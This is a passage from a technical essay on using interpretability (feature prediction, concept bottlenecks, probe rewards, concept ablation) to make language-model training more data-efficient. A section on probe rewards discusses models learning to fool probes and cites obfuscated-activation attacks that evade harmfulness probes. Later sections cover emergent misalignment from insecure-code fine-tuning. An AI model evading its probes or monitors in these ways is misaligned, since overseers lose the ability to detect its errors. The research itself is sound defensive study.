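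Changing the reward could save more data, because it can make a lesson stronger than the examples alone would. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Strengthening the correction made the models refuse more harmful requests without additional pairs, and it was the only method that did this fairly consistently without also making them refuse harmless ones. The data still has to contain enough of the lesson. When they tried to reduce flattery in general, which few of the pairs clearly showed, even a very strong correction made little difference, and the model's accuracy on other tasks began to fall.

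## Using a model's internal features as the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues used a model's features to correct an existing reward by cancelling out bold type. Features can also supply the training signal themselves. Ordinary training provides one correct token at each position or a single score for a whole answer, whereas a trained network computes thousands of numbers for every token. If some of those numbers are useful to another model, each example could teach that model more.

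### Predicting another model's features

Meta's CoCoMix, which Tack and colleagues published in February 2025, tests this in language pretraining. The helper is the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with its sparse autoencoder. For each token of training text, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text, and the autoencoder converts the activations at its middle layer into 32,768 features, of which 32 are active.
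2. A program scores each feature's influence by multiplying its value by the rate at which GPT-2's loss on the next token changes with it. It keeps the four features with the highest scores.
3. The new model predicts those four features from its own activations, at the sixth of its 24 layers in the largest version. Its training loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times the error on the features.
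4. The new model compresses its 32 strongest feature predictions into one list of numbers and inserts this into the sequence after the token. The remaining layers process both.

The influence score depends on the token that actually comes next, so the four target features contain some information about that token. The new model has to predict these features from the earlier text alone, and it no longer needs GPT-2 after training.

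With 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix reached the ordinary model's final loss after about 157 billion training tokens instead of 200 billion, which gives the multiplier of 1.27. Those counts include repeats, because all the text came from OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens. The ordinary model went through it about 22 times and CoCoMix about 17 times. The experiment therefore does not show whether CoCoMix could reach the same loss with less unique text.

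It also takes more computation. From the seventh layer on, the model processes two items for every token, so by a rough calculation each token needs about 1.7 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Even with 21.5% fewer tokens, the run would need about a third more computation overall.

Tack and colleagues also compared CoCoMix with distillation, in which the new model learns both to predict the actual next token and to match GPT-2's output probabilities. They trained each version on 20 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText (lower is better).

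| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

CoCoMix did best at every size, but distillation had a weak teacher. GPT-2 is much smaller than the two larger models, so they had little to gain from copying its predictions. Its features still helped, and one reason may be that the new model can give little weight to the useless ones. In the 386-million-parameter version, about 6% of the features had almost no weight in the step that compresses them.

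The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on the smallest model. Predicting the features without inserting them helped a little, and inserting the extra item without training it to predict features barely helped. Doing both worked much better. Choosing features by influence rather than by how active they were made training 17.5% more efficient. CoCoMix also beat a model with blank "pause" tokens inserted at the same layer. These tokens give a model extra computation but no extra information, so the extra computation does not account for the whole gain.

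### Whether the features had to be interpretable

CoCoMix does not require anyone to know what a feature means, so the features might have worked just as well if no one could interpret them.

The best evidence that the autoencoder mattered comes from another small-model experiment, in which the new model did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features. Tack and colleagues suggest that the raw activations contain noise that the autoencoder filters out. But this comparison also changed the kind of prediction, from choosing from a list to matching hundreds of exact values. A third version, using a list of arbitrary patterns that weren't meant to be interpretable, would have helped separate these effects.

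A later method comes close to that, with neither a helper model nor a sparse autoencoder. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model called ConceptLM averages its own activations over four tokens at a time and matches each average to the nearest entries in a set of codes that it learns during training. It then predicts the codes for the next four tokens and uses that prediction when it chooses each token. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM matched an ordinary GPT-2 design while training on 76% as many tokens, a multiplier of 1.32, which is slightly better than CoCoMix. The run used only 8 billion tokens, so there was little or no repetition.

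Processing the text in groups of four tokens may have contributed more to the gain than the codes did. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues kept the new architecture, including the grouping, but removed the training terms for learning and predicting codes. Perplexity on the main collection of text was 12.64 either way, though average accuracy on nine question-answering and word-prediction tests fell from 40.3% to 39.6%.

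Nobody appears to have published a test of CoCoMix on a model larger than 1.38 billion parameters. Researchers have tested ConceptLM at a larger scale once, by adding it to Llama 3.1 8B and continuing training on 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for the same model after ordinary continued training. New layers are hard to fit into a finished model, so this result is weak evidence about how well ConceptLM would work in a model of that size trained from scratch.

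The gain was much larger in image generation. A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise from them. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) added a second training task, called REPA. When the model processes a noisy image, the activations in its early layers must match, patch by patch, those that a separate, pretrained vision network produces for the clean image. The ordinary model took 7 million training steps to reach a score of 8.3 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. With REPA, it reached 7.9 in 400,000 steps, or 17.5 times fewer.

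This saves training time. Both models trained on the ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million images, but REPA went through it about 80 times instead of 1,400. DINOv2, the vision network used in the headline result, had been trained separately on 142 million images.

But most of the improvement did not depend on the extra images. Yu and colleagues tried several vision networks as teachers for a somewhat smaller model. After 400,000 steps, its score was 18.8 without a teacher, about 10 with DINOv2, and 11.9 with either DINO or MoCo v3, which normally train on ImageNet alone. These last two had trained on only the same images as the student, but had learned something from them that the diffusion model was very slow to learn by removing noise.

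Yu and colleagues chose the teachers for how well they recognise images, not for how interpretable they are. All of them helped, and those better at recognition generally helped more. Interpretability did contribute to the idea. Before designing REPA, the researchers used simple probes to compare what diffusion models and DINOv2 represent, and found that the diffusion models were well behind even after 7 million steps. They learned from this what the diffusion models were failing to learn, and used an ordinary teacher network to supply it.

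It is unclear why matching raw activations worked so well for images but badly in CoCoMix. One plausible reason is the quality of the teacher. DINOv2 represented the content of images much better than the diffusion models did, whereas GPT-2 was a small, old language model. An autoencoder may be most useful when the teacher is weak and only some of its features are worth copying.

### Models built around named concepts

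Some researchers choose the concepts themselves and require the model to use them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Each network first had to predict ten things a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then work out the grade from those predictions alone. Two versions of this design matched an ordinary network with about a quarter of the training X-rays. The method produced no comparable saving in recognising bird species.

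A bottleneck network needs fewer X-rays but more labels, because someone has to label the ten findings on every training image. An ordinary network trained on 1,000 X-rays needs 1,000 grades, while a bottleneck network trained on 250 needs 250 grades and 2,500 labels for the findings. This is worthwhile if patients are scarce and radiologists have time to do the labeling, but often there are plenty of patients and radiologists have little time.

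The startup Guide Labs has applied a related idea to language. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, routes most of its predictions through about 33,000 concepts that the company defined in advance and about 100,000 that the model learned during training. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data.

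If the performance were equal, the multiplier would be between 2 and 7. But other developers trained the comparison models on different text, and HRM-Text showed that the choice of text can make an enormous difference. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs also used other AI models to help label its training text with concepts, so a count that covered the whole pipeline would be higher.

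### Rewarding a model with a probe

After pretraining, a model already has features of its own, and a probe can turn one of them into a reward. The method is most attractive when good answers are expensive to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study from Goodfire, used it to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B in four stages:

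1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long factual answers. A stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found nearly 5 million claims in them and checked each with web searches. About 23% turned out to be unsupported.
2. The researchers told Gemma which claims were suspect, and it kept, withdrew or corrected each one. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the withdrawals and corrections.
3. The researchers trained four small probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's judgements. Two of the probes find suspect claims as Gemma writes, and the other two grade what it does about them.
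4. In reinforcement learning, a copy of Gemma, the student, wrote new withdrawals and corrections. The original Gemma, with its weights frozen, processed this text, and a probe converted its activations into a reward.

The reward is roughly the probability that Gemini would have accepted the correction. It is still a single number for a passage of about 180 tokens, so each attempt provides little more information than an ordinary score would. But the scores take little compute, so the researchers could train the student on nearly 12 million attempts, about 18 for each one that Gemini had graded.

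The trained model, combined with the probes that flag suspect claims, had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Most of this reduction came from flagging and correcting claims. Without that step, the trained model made 15.8 false claims per answer, 10% fewer than the original's 17.5. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made it more careful in the rest of the answer, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Even the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations when the probes flagged its claims and it inserted its own corrections.

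The system withdrew 36% of the false claims that the probes caught, but it corrected only 22% and mishandled the rest. A probe that detects a model's uncertainty about a date cannot supply the right date if the model never learned it.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade the first 300 steps of training would have cost $344,064 in web searches alone. Computing the probe rewards cost $3,818, which is 90 times less, but that figure excludes the labels used to train the probes. To produce those labels, Gemini checked the claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded the corrections. This comes to about 1.7 million searches, which would cost about $60,000 at the same price. With the labels included, the probe rewards are between five and six times cheaper, although developers could reuse the probes in later runs.

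A simpler alternative is to ask Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. To compare the two graders, the researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each suspect claim and used each grader to pick the best. The probes' choice was a successful correction or withdrawal 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the choice based on Gemma's own grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades had made the model hallucinate more. So Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its grades. This is the study's best evidence that reading the internals helped.

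The researchers also tried fine-tuning Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and withdrawals, without a probe. This reduced hallucinations by 39% when corrections were inserted into the answer. When they were kept separate, it reduced hallucinations by only 10%, compared with 31% for the probe reward. The length of the fine-tuning run suggests it used only the roughly 177,000 responses that Gemini had accepted. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so it has no obvious use for the rejected responses, whereas a probe learns from both.

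Getting more from the same labels is a form of data efficiency, but the study doesn't measure by what factor this reduces the number of labels needed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train probes on fewer and fewer labels until the advantage disappeared. They also tested the fine-tuned model only once, and reinforcement learning used far more computation.

### Whether the model learns to fool the probe

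The standard objection to this method is that the model may learn to fool the probe. A probe measures a pattern in the activations that usually accompanies, say, a true statement. If training rewards that pattern, the model may learn to produce it even when the statement is false. The reward would then be useless, and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to detect the problem.

There is good evidence that networks can do this. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model give a harmful answer without triggering a probe for harmfulness. They could often cut the share of attacks the probe caught from 100% to 0% while 90% of the attacks still worked. McGrath accepts in the Goodfire essay that simple versions of probe training fail in this way.

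Goodfire uses the frozen copy to keep the student from raising its reward by altering its own activations. The student's weights have no effect on the original Gemma's activations, so the student can change its reward only by writing different text. It might still discover phrases that the probe overrates, just as models learn to flatter human judges. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a frozen network to compute its reward, which is based on the strength of attention heads' outputs, so that the meaning of the score doesn't shift during training.

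In Goodfire's experiment, the student appeared to hallucinate less, rather than just produce errors the probe missed. Checks by Gemini using web searches also showed that hallucinations had fallen. The student made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so the drop was not simply due to vaguer answers. The probes also worked as well on the student's activations as on the frozen copy's, which would be surprising if training had made the student's errors harder to detect.

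Training also taught the student to give up true claims when the probes flagged them, which sometimes happens, about once per answer. Before training, Gemma kept such claims roughly 30% to 45% of the time. Afterwards, it almost never did. This happened because keeping a claim always earned zero reward, even if the claim was right, and not because the student had deceived the probe. In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections also disrupted the text, as when the model wrongly denied knowing a legal case and then kept retracting what it wrote about it.

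Gemini provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this. They also acknowledge that the student might begin to evade the probe with more training. The run lasted 360 steps, and the result is little evidence of what would happen in a much longer run or with a more capable student.

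### Choosing what to learn from each example

A reward, however cheap, still applies to a whole answer, whereas McGrath wants to select among the changes that each example would cause. For the example of arithmetic in pirate speech, McGrath calculated a score for every feature of a sparse autoencoder:

score_j = average over tokens t of a_j(t) × (d_j · g(t))

Here a_j(t) is how active feature j is at token t, d_j is the feature's direction in activation space, and g(t) is the gradient, the direction of change in the activations that would raise the loss fastest. The score is large when a feature is active and changing it would affect the loss a lot. Its sign shows whether training would strengthen or weaken the feature. The example strengthened features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have nothing to do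 with either lesson.

A made-up example shows why deleting the pirate direction from every update soon stops working. Suppose a model's tendency to talk like a pirate equals x + 0.2y, where x is the activity along the pirate direction and y is the activity along another direction that slightly affects pirate words. Both start at zero, and the model predicts the training text best when the total is 1. Normally, training would mostly change x. The table shows what happens if a developer holds x at a fixed value during training and lets it return to zero afterwards.

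| What the developer does to x during training | What y becomes | Pirate speech afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it at 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Pushes it down to −1 | 10 | 2 |
| Raises it to 1 | 0 | 0 |

If x cannot change, training takes longer but reaches the same total by increasing y. Lowering x makes the problem worse, because y has to make up the difference. Raising x works because the model already produces pirate speech while it trains on the text, so it has no error left to correct by learning.

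The last of these is called preventive steering. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it and a similar technique that uses the prompt instead, such as telling the model to talk like a pirate during training. McGrath lists preventive steering among the inspirations for intentional design.

Most experiments on selective learning concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this in a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Deleting those directions from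 the weight updates barely changed how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the deletion). Nadaf also cites an experiment on a smaller model in which steering away from such a direction during training raised the rate from 24% to 51%. Both results fit the made-up example.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations instead of the weight updates. It sets the activity along the chosen directions to zero on every pass during fine-tuning, and stops when training ends. This is stricter than editing the updates because it blocks the concept at that layer however the network produced it. The network could still learn to use other directions, as in the table, but it mostly did not in the researchers' fairly short runs. When they fine-tuned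 models on insecure code, the method reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions tenfold without adding or changing any training examples, and the models learned the coding task as well as before.

Researchers also tested concept ablation on tasks where a misleading cue pointed to the correct answer in every training example. More data of the same kind could not have taught the model to ignore the cue. A developer would normally have to collect examples in which the cue was wrong. Concept ablation can make those examples unnecessary if the cue corresponds to directions that a person can recognise.

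Removing a concept can also prevent the model from learning the intended behavior. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Giving that advice was itself a kind of recklessness, so it may have been impossible to separate from recklessness in general. Writing insecure code is a more distinct skill, which may be why Casademunt and colleagues could preserve it.

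Stopping training early is simpler than any of these methods and hard to beat. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the insecure-code task before they become broadly misaligned, so a developer can stop before the misalignment appears. At the last point before they became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. According to the paper, concept ablation better balances learning the task with avoiding the side effects, but it requires new interpretability work for each model.

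None of these experiments varied the number of training examples, so they do not give a data multiplier. They show that a developer can sometimes stop a model from learning something unwanted without collecting data to counteract it. Goodfire has not yet published an experiment measuring how many examples an expert's comment could replace.

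## Experiments that would tell the two views apart

Measuring how many examples an expert's comment can replace would settle only part of the disagreement. Optimists and sceptics also disagree about whether data savings last in larger training runs and whether understanding produces them. Five experiments could test these points, and researchers have already run parts of some of them.

### Measure the saving at several scales

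Researchers would train models with the ordinary method and with one based on interpretability, using perhaps 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. At each size, they would tune both methods and calculate a multiplier.

The scaling law L(D) = E + B/D^β shows what to look for. If the methods have the same floor E, setting their removable losses equal gives

multiplier = (B_old/B_new)^(1/β_old) × D^(β_new/β_old − 1)

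When the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale because D is raised to the power zero. When the new exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with D.

The table starts from β = 0.28, the exponent in the original Chinchilla study. One method halves B, and the other raises β to 0.30 and leaves B unchanged.

| Training tokens | Multiplier with B halved | Multiplier with β raised to 0.30 |
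|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| 100 billion | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 trillion | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 trillion | 11.9 | 11.8 |

The last column arbitrarily assumes that the two methods would have equal loss at a single token of data. Whether or not that holds, the multiplier nearly doubles with each ten-thousandfold increase in data. The constant gain is still larger at any scale developers can reach today, so a tenfold saving does not require a better exponent. A better exponent matters because it could turn a small saving into a large one as data increases.

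Sceptics expect a small multiplier that stays constant or shrinks. Optimists can hope for one that grows, because in modular addition the right structure reduced the required examples from about p^(5/3) to about p, a saving that grows with p. If the multiplier doubled between 1 and 100 billion tokens, sceptics would have reason to take the method seriously, even if the multiplier had only reached 3. A fall from 1.5 to 1.05 would be reason to expect little from the method in a commercial model.

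Most existing results for language point to constant gains. Kim and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for their three recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found almost identical exponents for computation in a modern transformer and one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. But replacing LSTMs with transformers did change the exponent.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the scaling exponents of current language models are fixed. They attribute the exponent for training time to softmax, the step that produces a model's probabilities. Softmax shrinks the gradients as the model's predictions sharpen, so the removable loss falls roughly as one over the cube root of training time, whatever the text. With an exponent of 1/3, halving B gives a multiplier of 8, and a multiplier of 10 requires cutting B by 54%. Liu and Gore also think that the number of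 training steps limits pretraining more than the supply of unique text does. The experiment should therefore vary unique tokens and passes over the data separately. Otherwise, faster training could look like better use of the text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent from the text itself:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c).
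2. With D training tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about D^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context only up to a length of about D^(1/2c).
3. Longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the part that context can remove shrinks as n^(−g). Substituting the usable length for n gives a loss that falls as D^(−g/2c).

The predicted exponent, g/2c, closely matched those of small GPT-2 and Llama-style models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia. If the text sets the exponent, a new training method can change only B. But the derivation assumes that a model has to detect long-range links in its training data. A network given some of that structure in advance would not have to detect it all from the data, so optimists could still hope for a better exponent.

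Chemistry gives a clear example of a changed exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. A network without this rule built in had a data exponent of 0.31, while three designs with it had exponents of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75. Even at 0.39, the multiplier would grow about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in data. Penalising the ordinary network for breaking the rule raised its exponent only slightly. However, physicists knew this symmetry long before anyone trained a network on molecules, and nobody knows of an equally exact rule for language.

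Other proposals for changing exponents are further from practice. In a simplified regression problem, Ramani and Jain (2026) raised the exponent for model size from about 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimizer (*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*). Liu and Gore cite evidence that in language models the Muon optimizer gives a constant speedup instead. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that pruning the data or changing the order of training could improve exponents. In a simulation, *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) doubles the exponent by replacing d examples with about 16√d weighted ones. That would reduce a million examples to 16,000, but the method still requires collecting the full million first.

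Exponents are hard to measure precisely. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla results gave 0.37 instead of 0.28, a much larger difference than the 0.02 in the table. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the usual formula fits badly when models repeat their data. The formula implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models, but in the paper's runs larger models gained more. The paper's replacement formula predicted losses at a larger data budget with about a fifth of the usual formula's error.

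Extrapolated losses depend heavily on the choice of formula. For very large models, the formula from Xu and colleagues has a loss floor of 0.31 and an exponent of 0.125. It gives a loss of about 1.0 at 10 trillion tokens, while Kim and colleagues' fitted curves never fall below about 1.9. Researchers should therefore measure the multiplier directly at each size instead of extrapolating from a few small runs.

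The cellular automata of Lee and colleagues are the best candidate for a multiplier that grows with data in language. The multiplier rose from 1.3 at 32 billion tokens to 1.6 at 98 billion. If it kept growing by the same factor each time the data tripled, it would reach about 4 at 15 trillion tokens. But this extrapolates from two rounded figures, and the model trained on 98 billion tokens was also larger than the other.

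### Take the understanding out

A method that uses interpretable features may save data for reasons unrelated to interpretability. CoCoMix, which trains a new model to predict GPT-2's sparse-autoencoder features, would be a good method to test for this. Its targets for each token are four of 32,768 features, which together can carry at most about 55 bits of information.

In a control experiment, researchers would keep GPT-2 and the rest of the procedure but replace the autoencoder's directions with 32,768 random ones. They would match the two versions on how often each label appears and how well the labels predict the next token, so that neither gets more useful information. A third version would learn from GPT-2's raw activations, and a fourth from its output probabilities.

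Sceptics expect the interpretable features and the random directions to perform about equally, because they think any rich signal from a trained model would help. Optimists expect the interpretable features to do clearly better. If the features gave a multiplier of 1.27 and the random directions gave 1.25, almost all of the gain would come from GPT-2. Most of it would come from the autoencoder if the random directions gave only 1.05.

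Tack and colleagues have run part of this test, using raw activations and distillation but not random directions. Models distilled from GPT-2 fell behind ordinarily trained models partway through training, especially on mathematical text rather than the general web text GPT-2 had learned from. A fairer test would use a teacher much better than the student.

Even if training with the features clearly worked better, that would not show that human understanding helped, because CoCoMix works without anyone reading a feature's description. To test whether understanding helps, one group of developers could read the descriptions to choose which features to strengthen, while a second group did the same with the descriptions shuffled among the features. If both groups saved the same amount of data, the descriptions contributed nothing.

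Lee and colleagues ran a control of this kind for artificial data, giving some models a preliminary stage of 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, about ten times the amount of automata data. Models that started with automata still had 5% lower perplexity and reached the same loss 1.4 times sooner, so extra early training alone cannot explain the gain. To test whether induction heads explain it, researchers could compare two sets of automata that compress equally well but produce different numbers of induction heads. If both sets reduced the amount of text needed equally, the heads would probably not be the cause.

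### Count every token or allow no helper

A contest with a fixed data limit can stop entrants from leaving a helper model's training data out of their count. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that come close to doing this. Entrants may not use an outside model's weights, hidden states or output probabilities, except that they may distil from its probabilities if they count the words it was trained on toward their own limit. The first BabyLM challenge had a similar rule in one track, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

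These rules would exclude CoCoMix, whose targets come from GPT-2's hidden states. But they let an approved outside model write training text or grade the entrant's output. Only the words the entrant's own model reads or generates count toward the limit, so an outside model trained on trillions of words could write the whole training set. Feedback from outside models has not helped much so far. In the previous contest, no entry in the track for learning from a teacher beat the entries in the main track.

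A stricter version could give entrants the 100 million tokens of the NanoGPT Slowrun and nearly unlimited computation. They could study the inside of any model, as long as they had trained it on only those tokens. The whole-pipeline count would then be 100 million tokens for everyone.

An interpretability entry would have to beat methods that reuse a trained model but don't require understanding how it works. Kim and colleagues had one 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on the original text. The first model was trained on no extra data, so the improvement came from better use of the same text.

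If the optimists are right, an entrant who can see what the first model failed to learn should do better than this. Sceptics expect larger ensembles and better tuning to keep winning. It would be strong evidence for the optimists if an entry that used interpretability set a record, and its team then needed twice as much text to match that record with the interpretability part removed. A record by an entry that combined twenty changes would be ambiguous until someone removed them one at a time.

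It would help to run the same test under BabyLM's limit of about ten passes over the data, which the organisers introduced after more computation correlated with better results in 2024. A method that won only under this limit would be saving computation that Slowrun entrants could add, whereas winning both contests would mean it was learning something from the text that entrants had not gained by adding computation.

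### Move a mechanism into a field with little data

Developers need data savings most where data is scarce, as in robotics and parts of biology. Researchers could take a mechanism they understand from language models, such as the induction circuit, and build it into a network that learns to control a robot, without copying any weights. They would then count how many demonstrations the robot needs to reach a given success rate.

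A network that starts from random weights is too weak a comparison on its own, so a second network should start with layers copied from a language model, and a third should first train on artificial sequences. Suppose training from scratch takes 1,000 demonstrations, starting with copied layers takes 250, and building in the mechanism takes 100. Building in the mechanism then reduces the data tenfold compared with training from scratch, but only the 2.5-fold reduction compared with copying comes from understanding the mechanism.

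Sceptics predict that copying will do at least as well. Lee and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that models trained on language transfer to image recognition and protein folding. They also cite Mirchandani and colleagues, who found that language models can continue numerical patterns and help control robots by learning from a prompt. Both groups reused trained models without extracting a mechanism. Because attention layers accounted for most of the benefit in Lee and colleagues' own experiments, copying only those layers would be a hard baseline to beat.

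The molecular networks show what success might look like. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated part of their study using only 1% of the 34 million training molecules, with 100 passes over that subset. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of each molecule, an easy way to teach it the symmetry, stopped it from overfitting. The network with the symmetry built in still did better, and its lead grew as training went on. A result like this would support interpretability only if researchers found such a rule inside a trained network before people in the field had thought of it.

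A result in one field would be ambiguous if the researchers had tried many mechanisms and reported only the best. They should choose the mechanism in advance and try it in at least two fields. If it did better than copied weights in each, a sceptic would have good reason to reconsider. If copied weights repeatedly did better, even against mechanisms that researchers understood well, optimists should expect little from this route.

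### Predict the saving in advance

The most demanding test is to forecast which changes to training will save data before anyone tries them. An independent team would list candidate changes. Interpretability researchers would examine trained models, choose the most promising candidates and predict the factor by which each would reduce the data needed. A second group would search blindly with the same budget. A third group, made up of experienced engineers, would choose without looking inside the models, because good intuition could also produce a high hit rate.

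Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates work, and the budget covers 100 training runs. Testing 100 candidates at random would find two that work, on average. If the interpretability researchers spend half their budget on analysis, they can test only 50 candidates, so they need a hit rate of 4% to match the random search. Finding five would be impressive, since a random set of 50 would contain five or more working candidates only about 0.2% of the time.

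Sceptics expect the groups to find about the same number of improvements for the same money. Optimists expect the interpretability researchers to find several times as many and to forecast roughly how large each one will be. The sizes matter because ten correctly forecast savings of 3% would show that the researchers' understanding is useful, but would still fall far short of a tenfold saving.

Cagnetta and colleagues set a good standard for precision, because their formula gives a specific exponent with no adjustable numbers. But they used trained models to estimate one of the formula's inputs, and they forecast the results of ordinary training, not of an improvement to it. Patterning comes closer to the proposed test, but Wang and Murfet were wrong about how one of their two kinds of string would work, and they did not forecast a data saving.

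In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to use research findings in this way. Their autonomous research system, Qiushi Engine, entered BabyLM's 10-million-word track with a model that averaged 42.02 over nine measures. It then ran controlled experiments on what models learn from limited text. When nearby words are enough to predict the answer, for example, training does little to teach a model to use a relevant fact from earlier in the passage. The system therefore designed further training that hid more of the nearby clues. The resulting model scored 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026.

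Two runs of this training from the same starting model both beat ordinary continued training, so the improvement was probably not luck. But a gain of 0.23 points is small and can't be converted directly into a data multiplier. The findings came mainly from how models performed on controlled tasks, not from analyzing circuits. Yang and colleagues also did not compare the system with a blind search that used the same resources.

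A result would be hardest to interpret if someone found a large saving by search and explained it afterwards. Suppose AI agents discovered a new optimizer that needed a tenth of the data, and researchers then showed that it made certain circuits form earlier. Sceptics would credit the search, while optimists would say the explanation could lead to more savings. Researchers could test the explanation by using it to predict something new, such as a kind of text where the optimizer would not help, or a second change that would save a stated amount of data.
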